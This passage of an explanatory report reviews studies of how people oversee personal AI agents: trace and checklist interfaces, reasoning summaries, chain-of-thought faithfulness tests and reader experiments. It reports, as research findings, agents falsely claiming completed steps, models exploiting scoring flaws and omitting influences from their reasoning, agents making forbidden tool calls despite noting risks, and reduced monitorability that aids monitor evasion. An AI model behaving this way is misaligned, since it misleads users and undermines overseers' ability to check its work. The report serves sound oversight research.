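Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then recombined the checklist and the process in a new interface. It kept the full trace and added a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the highlighted text and screenshots that served as evidence.

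Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong. They saw four runs in the new interface and four in a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. They had about five minutes per run and could use the web freely.

The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who correctly spotted an error took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the 41-second difference by the typical spread of about 62 seconds gives a *g* of −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that the new interface was faster.

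Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18), a gain of two verdicts out of 48. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

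People caught no more errors with the new interface. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, people were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. Confidence after a missed error rose by 1.18 points, a large effect (*g* = 0.85).

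These estimates are all imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in finding errors is −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving. The interval for confidence after a missed error is 0.01 to 1.88, and each average is based on only 11 missed errors. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is compatible with a large improvement or a moderate decline. Many participants also used the web to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

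Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers placed the ticks by hand to match the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. A user who relied on that tick was relying on the agent's own report, presented more convincingly. Participants also tended to check the parts where a right answer would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

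In the dental errand, a checklist built this way would show a tick beside "Sam knows" if the agent claimed to have told him, even if it hadn't. Checking claims against the harness's log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest, would prevent that. It wouldn't help with the aquarium, because the tool calls don't show whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

### Confidence without detection

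*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a larger study of people working with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants were warned in the introduction to the study that the checks covered only basic functionality.

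Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they handed in code with the defect still there, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They were reviewing code instead of a trace, but a passed check can mislead in the same way as a column of successful calls in a log, because both can be accurate and yet have no bearing on the part that is wrong.

Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so familiarity with a tool may not make someone better at catching its mistakes. That is a problem for personal agents, because people use them for insurance forms, travel and other matters they may know little about.

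The study also suggests that people may look harder after seeing the agent's results, especially a recent failure. Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks, although practice may explain part of the increase. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the tasks' widely varying difficulty, though the last figure comes from only six people. If the difference holds up, one correct task may be enough to make people check less carefully again.

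Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. They also spent longer on defects that they fixed, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but some of that time presumably went on the repair. A user deciding whether to trust a result might learn more by asking "Did I check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "Am I sure?"

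### Looking something up in a trace

Other researchers have tried to make traces easier to navigate. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer that runs on the user's own computer and shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open a desk to see the files the agent produced, a timeline of how long each part took, and a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results. The viewer mainly supports Hermes, the agent with the small memory files.

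Eight people answered questions about long research runs, using AgentGUI for one run and Hermes's own dashboard for another. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average.

The quiz included questions about what the agent had done, how long it had taken and which files it had made, and gave guidance on where to find the answers. Looking up a known item is part of checking an agent's work, and a faster answer would help a user who already wonders whether Sam got the message. But the study didn't ask people to find a mistake without telling them where to look, so the 38% isn't evidence that they would catch more mistakes.

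Another viewer has a similar limitation. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a test in which five people searched for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times, and acknowledges that such tasks may favour a visual display.

AgentGUI can also have a second model do some of the checking. This "manager" breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, and sends the agent back if something is missing. In a test where small models had to produce 15 files, one audit by the manager raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The manager could detect that no message went to Sam, but the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the test doesn't show whether the manager would detect an invented price.

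*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses that harder problem with a test called AgentMonBench. Automated monitors must find consequential choices that the agent made without telling the user, and point to the evidence so that the user can verify them. The agent's estimate of the youth price is one such choice. If a monitor reported it, the user would not have to search the trace, but would still have to judge whether the estimate was acceptable.

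### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that users should take part in decisions during the run, and that better review afterwards is the wrong goal. By the time the user sees a finished spreadsheet, each decision has affected the ones after it, and a mistake that would have been obvious when the agent made it may be hard to find.

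In an initial study, eight people used an Excel agent that paused after each step. They liked the pauses but often didn't know what to question, and all of them wanted something like a "second pair of eyes". Five were reluctant to make corrections because they couldn't predict what else would change.

The system that followed, PISTA, also works in steps, pausing when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a choice that will affect later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, explains its purpose and suggests questions or edits. If a user's correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare them. Showing the formula leaves users much less to check, because one formula may fill 500 cells. In the dental errand, the equivalent would be one line with the old and new appointment times, shown before the agent submits the form.

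Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them. With PISTA, they gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done and felt more in control. Twelve said they felt more ownership of the result.

Users' results were only slightly better with PISTA. They completed 53% of the required parts with it and 50% without it. Each task had five parts, so the average gain was less than a fifth of one part. They detected 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 without, but these totals include issues the tool flagged as well as those users found themselves, and the paper reports no significant difference.

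Sabouri and colleagues conclude that users caught errors that a review afterwards would have missed. Their evidence is mostly participants' comments. One participant, for example, said PISTA drew their attention to a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. These accounts are believable, but the comparison system offered only a summary of its changes. The experiment didn't include a well-designed review of the finished work, such as a list of formulas and assumptions, so it can't show that taking part while the agent works is better than such a review.

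PISTA also made people trust the agent more, although accuracy barely changed. This is uncomfortably close to what happened with the green ticks. One participant said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues see the added trust as a benefit of having watched the work develop, which may be right when the agent's work is good.

### When the agent should interrupt

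People who can intervene don't always do so at the right moment. Participants with the aquarium task could watch the agent and take over at any time, but most still missed important assumptions. Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the ticket price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen at the time.

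Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied this more directly, with 48 people supervising agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how users divided the work with the agent and how closely they were involved. The strategy more reliably affected how often users faced a problematic action than whether they managed to correct one that they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with equally strong gains in correcting them. Interviews suggested that intervening depended on people recognizing that a risky moment called for their judgement, not just on having the controls to intervene.

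This is a reason to agree on a plan beforehand, but not to rely on the user to find its flaws. Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier work in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people, much as plausible processes misled the Magentic-UI participants. A plan may still help by limiting what the agent does, even if the user overlooks a flaw when approving it.

Users can also combine review with earlier involvement. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who set limits in advance, planned with their agents, monitored them during the run and reviewed the results afterwards. For a personal agent, the sensible mix depends largely on the consequences of a mistake. A wrong total for aquarium passes does no harm until someone spends money based on it, so review afterwards may be enough. An email needs a check before it is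 sent, because even with a perfect trace the user would discover a wrong recipient too late.

People delegate errands so that they can do something else, which makes it hard to keep them involved. PISTA's frequent pauses suit someone already working at a spreadsheet, but would defeat the purpose of an agent that works overnight. One compromise is to attract the user's attention only when necessary. *Sidekick* (2026) tested cues that show an agent's state while its user works on another task. It reports that the cues made users more aware of what the agent was doing and let them step in when errors occurred, without disrupting their main work.

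Someone still has to decide which choices are important enough to interrupt the user. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every small decision would overburden people, and suggest that agents interrupt for important choices and list the remaining assumptions for later review. Sometimes the agent cannot work out what the user wants without asking. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed wanted three different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices.

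The missing youth price would have been another good reason for the agent to interrupt. A short message saying that it couldn't find the price would have reached all six users, including the three who never noticed the estimate, although the users would still have had to find the right price.

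## How reasoning is shown to users, and how well it matches what the model did

The tool calls in the aquarium task don't show whether the agent found the youth ticket price or guessed it, but the model's reasoning text might. If the model wrote "no youth price listed, so I'll estimate one" before it did the sum, a user who read that line would know to check the price. However, many products hide the reasoning text or replace it with a summary, and even the full text can leave out something that influenced the model.

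### Raw, summarized or hidden

A model writes reasoning text the same way it writes an answer, one token at a time, with each token depending on the text before it. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Labels separate it from the answer so that the surrounding software can handle the two differently. For example, gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, puts its reasoning in a channel called "analysis" and its answer in one called "final", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Many models can also reason between tool calls, so in the dental errand the model might write one passage before the calendar search and another after the clinic's page loads.

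People who run an open-weight model like this one on their own machines can read the raw reasoning text. Access to this text also let Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…*, score the reasoning of 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, notes in its *Reasoning Tokens* documentation that most models return their reasoning but some, such as OpenAI's o-series, do not.

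OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning text of their main hosted models. The table draws on their developer guides: OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's guide to Gemini 3. OpenAI's reason for withholding it comes from an earlier guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written when o3 was a current model.

| Model | By default | On request | Reason for withholding raw text |
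|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No reasoning text | A summary | Safety |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Empty reasoning blocks | A summary | Preventing misuse |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | No reasoning text | A summary | None given in the guide |
| gpt-oss, run by the user | Raw text | Not needed | Not applicable |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra seems to have similar options. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, describes a summary option in a guide that uses Astra as its example.

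These settings are for developers. An app built on Claude has to request the summary and display it, so two apps using the same model can show different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the harness sends back so that the model can continue from it. A user could therefore have all the reasoning for the dental errand on their computer but be unable to read it.

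Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably solve this problem. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in a reply. With GPT-5.5, the software normally discards the reasoning after each turn. If the user asks the next day why the agent chose Thursday, the model no longer has its original reasoning and has to write a new explanation. Recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, so they can use it when they answer.

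### OpenClaw's /reasoning command

OpenClaw's `/reasoning` command controls whether users see the model's reasoning text, which is hidden by default, according to OpenClaw's documentation. With `/reasoning on`, the text arrives as a separate message that begins with "Thinking". With `/reasoning stream`, the user sees the text while the model is writing, if the chat app supports live previews, and then gets the final answer without it. The `on` setting therefore suits someone who will be away during the run and wants to read the reasoning afterwards.

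The `/reasoning` command is separate from `/think`, which sets how much the model reasons. A user can turn `/reasoning` on and still see no reasoning, because OpenClaw can only display what the provider sends. Some models also need a second setting. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, doesn't reason in OpenClaw until the user chooses a thinking level.

OpenClaw also has heartbeats, which are periodic prompts for the agent to check whether anything needs attention. The user normally receives only the final reply from these, even though they are less likely to be watching. They can include the reasoning through a separate setting.

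### What a summary adds and loses

Suppose the model wrote this while choosing the dental appointment: "Thursday 9:30 or Friday 11:00. Memory has them at home on Thursdays, but that entry is from January. Could be out of date. Should I ask? Thursday's earlier and they like mornings. Go with Thursday."

A summary might read: "I'm comparing the two free slots. Thursday at 9:30 suits the user's preference for mornings, and they work from home that day." It gives the right choice and two of the reasons, and it is easier to read. But it leaves out the doubt about the January entry and the question the model decided not to ask, which are the most useful parts for a user who changed jobs in the spring.

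Long reasoning needs shortening. According to OpenAI, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. Twenty thousand tokens would be about 14,000 words, which is too much to read about a routine task such as making a dental appointment.

Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning is never given the summary. The company says that summarizing "preserves the key ideas". Outsiders can't easily check this, because no setting returns the raw reasoning. Even a competent summarizer might leave out a doubt that the model raised and then dismissed, since the doubt didn't affect the outcome.

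Summaries can also sound like the model's own words. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for the capital of France, and the summary begins, "I'm looking at a straightforward question". It later mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris."

A model may reason without producing a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that each reasoning step has an encrypted record but that its summary may be empty. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed that o3 sometimes omitted summaries, particularly when developers gave it tools. Agents use tools almost constantly, so the omissions affected the runs where a summary would have been most useful. The same reply announced an improved process for GPT-5 models.

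Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, such as "The clinic confirmed the change. Messaging Sam next." Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching, not as reasoning. When a developer requests summaries, the updates come back in the same format as the reasoning, so the app can't tell them apart. A user might mistake the note about Sam for a log entry, but the model wrote it before making the call.

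### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well reasoning text reflects the factors that produced the answer. Researchers usually don't know what all those factors were, so they test faithfulness by adding one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

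Disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one)

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 60 answers that didn't change, because the hint may not have influenced them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, placing hints in the user's question. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), they found that explanations "can be systematically unfaithful". Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models depended on their reasoning at all by cutting the reasoning text short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with filler. If a model gives the same answer after someone puts a mistake in the middle of its reasoning, it probably didn't rely on that part.

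The two tests can give different results for the same text. A model might mention the hint in a passage that had no effect on its answer, or rely heavily on its written arithmetic without mentioning the hint. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), later work found that answers often didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, even when it was long and plausible, and that the reasoning's influence was concentrated in short stretches of text.

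Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that the study used six kinds of hint and that the models disclosed them in well under 20% of cases. That can't be true of every model tested, since *Lie to Me* (2026) cites 39% for DeepSeek R1 from the same study. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models also learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored without mentioning it in their reasoning. The researchers concluded that reading the reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

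*Lie to Me* reports much higher rates of faithful reasoning, but they depend on the scoring method. A Claude Sonnet model judged 69.7% of cases faithful, while an automated process that combined text matching with another model gave 82.6% for the same data. The scoring method alone changed the result by about 13 points, which is a good reason not to compare percentages across studies.

In the same paper, a simple keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. Keyword matching is crude, but it is unlikely to explain all of the nearly 59-point gap. When a product hides the reasoning, users who see only the reply may miss the only place where the model mentioned what had influenced it.

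### Preferences found in emails and notes

Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message. A personal agent also gets information from emails, notes and memory files, which reach the model as tool call results. Gema and colleagues tested whether it matters which way the hint arrives.

The scenarios invited an opinion on a topic such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. In 5,000 samples, the model also received evidence of what the user would prefer to hear, and another 100 samples had no such evidence. The evidence came from a profile, emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history. Sometimes it was part of the user's message, and sometimes the same text arrived as the result of a tool call. It was either a summary that stated the preference or the original material, from which the model had to infer it.

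Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. The reasoning had to record a decision to adapt the answer to it. They used three rates:

Following rate = (answers that match the preference) / (all answers counted)

Recording rate = (matching answers whose reasoning records the decision) / (matching answers)

Unrecorded rate = following rate × (1 − recording rate)

If 50 of 100 answers match the user's preference, and the reasoning for 30 of those includes a decision to adapt to it, the recording rate is 30/50 = 0.6. The other 20 answers match the preference with no recorded decision, so the unrecorded rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

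All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. The share of answers that matched the preference with no record of the decision was 3 to 21 points higher when the preference came from a tool. At the lower of its two reasoning settings, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave such answers about a quarter of the time when it had to infer the preference from material returned by a tool.

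Some of these matches may be coincidence, because a model can arrive at the user's view without being influenced by it. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence. But models may pay less attention to preferences they find through tools. If so, more of the matches with those preferences would be coincidences, with no influence to record, which could explain part of the gap.

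Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became worse at recording preferences from the user's message. More reasoning helped the gpt-oss models in every condition but made no clear difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to judge how far each answer had been adapted to the user. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read the context, the answer and the reasoning. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the score when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the reasoning in every condition. People may use the reasoning differently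 from these models, but the small gains suggest that it would add little for someone who can already see the context and the answer.

The experiment was simpler than a real run because the researchers wrote the tool call in advance and each model gave a single response. An automated judge produced the scores, and a second judge confirmed the main pattern but gave different absolute rates. So the direction of the result is well supported for these models, but it's harder to say how often an agent doing errands would leave out a preference.

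*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for signs inside a model that it has settled on a tool call before it writes any reasoning. It then strengthens or suppresses that signal to see how the text changes. If the decision comes first, the reasoning may be a justification for it, which could mislead a user who reads the reasoning before seeing the action.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

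A model needs little reasoning to adapt an opinion to the user's politics. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have written the reasoning as an optional report, without needing it to reach their answers, and that harder tasks might give different results.

The argument for expecting this is that a model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token, so on a task that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the limit in 2026, using the term "opaque serial depth" for the amount of sequential work a model can do without readable text.

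A model can probably choose between two dental appointments without writing out any reasoning. It is much harder to find a weekend when eight relatives are free, the trains are running and the cottage is available. If the model rules out the second weekend in May because an aunt is away, it will probably have to write that down to use it later. A user who reads this reasoning could then notice that the aunt is actually away in June.

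Emmons and colleagues tested the argument in 2025 and reached the conclusion in their title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Gema and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which agents did multi-step tasks with access to files. When the agents exploited a flaw in the scoring, 72% of the episodes contained an explicit rationale for doing so. A reader would have had a good chance of catching those episodes, but not the other 28%.

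Reasoning can be useful to a reader even if nobody has shown that it describes how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness to the model's workings from monitorability, which is whether someone reading the text can detect a particular behaviour. In one test, a monitor could tell which answers a hint from an authority had changed, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In another, on software vulnerabilities, the researchers found evidence inside the model of information that influenced its output, but a monitor that had been given the correct answer did no better than one that always chose the most common verdict.

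*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds a similar split in models trained to reason more briefly. After this training, the reasoning was usually a worse guide to how the model would answer related questions, which is how the paper measures faithfulness. In most cases, though, it still revealed outside influences about as often as before. Some training methods shortened the reasoning by 40–65% without making it less faithful.

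I find the argument from hard tasks convincing for the working itself, but it doesn't cover every influence on the result.

The model has to write down the dates it is comparing, but a remembered liking for the seaside can make it favour one cottage without being mentioned, because that influence needs no intermediate steps. The hint tests measure this kind of influence.

The argument also depends on how much a model can do between one written token and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, in GPT-6 Astra, and that this alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

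In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with previous models, in a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said its evidence that such models could evade monitoring came largely from tests that instructed them to do so. It also said Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

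### What to infer and what to check

Users can learn more from what reasoning text includes than from what it omits. A line such as "no youth price listed, so I'll estimate one" gives the user a specific detail to check, but the agent may also have made estimates that the text doesn't mention.

An agent can also act against its own sensible reasoning. *Mind the GAP* includes a measure for cases where an agent explicitly mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. In the dental errand, the agent might write that it should ask about Thursday and then submit the form without asking.

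| In the reasoning text | What the user may infer | What to check in the log |
|---|---|---|
| "That entry is from January. Should I ask?" | The memory may be out of date | Whether the agent asked, and which date it submitted |
| "The clinic doesn't charge for late changes" | The model considered a fee | What the clinic's page returned |
| "Next, I'll message Sam" | The model planned to send a message | Whether a call sent it, to whom, and with what result |
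| "Thursday is the earliest slot" | This may have been one of the reasons | Which slots the page listed; the log can't confirm the reason |
| Nothing about memory | Very little, since memory may still have mattered | Whether the agent read a memory file, though the harness may have loaded the entry at the start |

To find out whether the remembered line about Thursdays mattered, the user can follow the researchers' method by removing the line, starting a new session and asking the agent which slot it would choose, without letting it book anything. If it now picks Friday, the line probably made a difference. Models can give different answers to the same question, so it's worth asking more than once, both with and without the line.

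## What people conclude from reading an agent's reasoning

Most users who open an agent's reasoning text will read it once and decide whether the agent did the right thing. Few will delete a memory and repeat a question to find out whether the memory affected the answer. Readers can misjudge the agent because the text is an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer, or because they misread an accurate one.

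Suppose the agent chose the time of the dental appointment because of the line about working from home on Thursdays, but its reasoning includes only the user's preference for mornings. The reasoning is unfaithful and would mislead even a perfect reader. Now suppose the agent writes that the entry is from January and may be out of date, and the user concludes that the agent checked it. In this case the reasoning is accurate, but the user has misread it. A better display might prevent the misreading, but it can't show an influence that the model never wrote down.

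Readers can also miss a mistake that is written in the reasoning. If a model adds two ticket prices wrongly and writes out the sum, the text may accurately record a wrong calculation. The hint tests check for unfaithful text and need no human readers. The experiments with readers mostly test whether people misread the text, miss its mistakes or give it too much weight.

### Which sentence led to which?

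Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They used reasoning that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 grade-school maths problems. To test a sentence's influence, they deleted it, kept everything else the same, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They turned off the randomness in the models' output so that only the deletion could change the result.

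In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. Participants read the reasoning up to the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters", and chose the earlier sentence it depended on.

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | Repeats the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres |
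| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | Proposes to start by understanding the components |

The answer is C. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Participants saw this replacement as a hint. B is tempting because it contains the distance, but without B the model could still read the distance in the problem.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions. They averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the top score was 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience of reading such text. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most common answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants averaged 38% on questions about DeepSeek's reasoning and 21% on those about Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

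This experiment tested a narrow kind of misreading. It counted any change in the meaning of the next sentence, even if the model would have reached the same final answer. Someone could fail every question and still notice a wrong multiplication. The results give more reason to distrust a reader's explanation of why the model did something. In the dental reasoning, the doubt about the January entry comes just before the choice of Thursday, so a user would probably assume that the model considered the doubt and chose Thursday anyway. The order of the sentences is weak evidence of that. Some sentences may not have contributed to the answer at all, since *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds signs that models write many steps after the answer is settled.

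### Does reasoning help people reject wrong answers?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The questions were hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who could follow the working but would rarely be able to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

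Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the raw reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
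| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. In the paper's table, however, people who read the raw reasoning accepted many more right answers than with the answer alone, but about the same number of wrong ones, so the reasoning didn't help them catch errors. People who read arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Their rate was seven points lower than with the answer alone, but each percentage is based on about 100 verdicts, so the difference could easily be chance.

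The last column shows how often people felt the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The argument for the answer was rated helpful most often, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it afterwards. R1's own reasoning was rated helpful least often. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they didn't, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their verdicts were correct.

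The ratings in Palod and colleagues' study suggest that readers can't tell whether reasoning is a real record of the model's work from how well it seems to explain the answer, though the study didn't measure how faithful R1's reasoning was. If an agent has lost its original reasoning and writes a new explanation the next day, users could find the new one more satisfying even though it is less informative than the original.

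### When the user knows something the model doesn't

Users often know things that their personal agent doesn't, such as a recent change of job. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) recreated this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, the strongest of the three predictors, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

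Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, while the others saw either a brief or an extensive version. When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one. Shortening the reasoning therefore barely reduced agreement with the AI.

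The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the reasoning was hidden, 16.2 when it was brief and 15.0 when it was extensive. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. That conclusion may overstate the harm. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was usually sensible, so they had less room to improve.

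This experiment tests how much weight people give to reasoning, not whether the reasoning is faithful or whether people can find a flaw in it. Agreement rose by only about four points, so most people still used what they knew. But the researchers had reminded them of exactly what information the AI lacked, whereas a user who reads a fluent argument for a Thursday appointment has to remember the new commute without a reminder.

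### Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's verdict and the model's reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

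| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Some readers reported errors even in sound reasoning, so the 39.4% probably overstates how many noticed the missing step. But some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating. Confident wording also made people less critical. They reported errors in 40.5% of the confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of the hedged ones, though they trusted the model about the same in both cases.

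People who overlooked an error trusted the model almost as much (3.12 out of 7) as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Trust was also strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82). The correlation may be stronger for moral questions, because readers have their own opinions and there is no answer to look up.

Park and colleagues tested whether readers missed flaws in the reasoning text, not whether the text faithfully reflected how the model reached its answer. Their result matters for agents because an unsupported assumption often appears as a missing step. In the aquarium task, for example, a reader would have to notice that the reasoning never mentioned finding the youth price. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models, according to an automated judge.

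A second model can help users check an agent's reasoning if they ask it the right question. When asked generally to find errors, the model caught 31% of missing steps. When given a list of flaw types, it caught 79%. With either prompt, it wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% of missing steps but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

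### Plain text, plans and graphs
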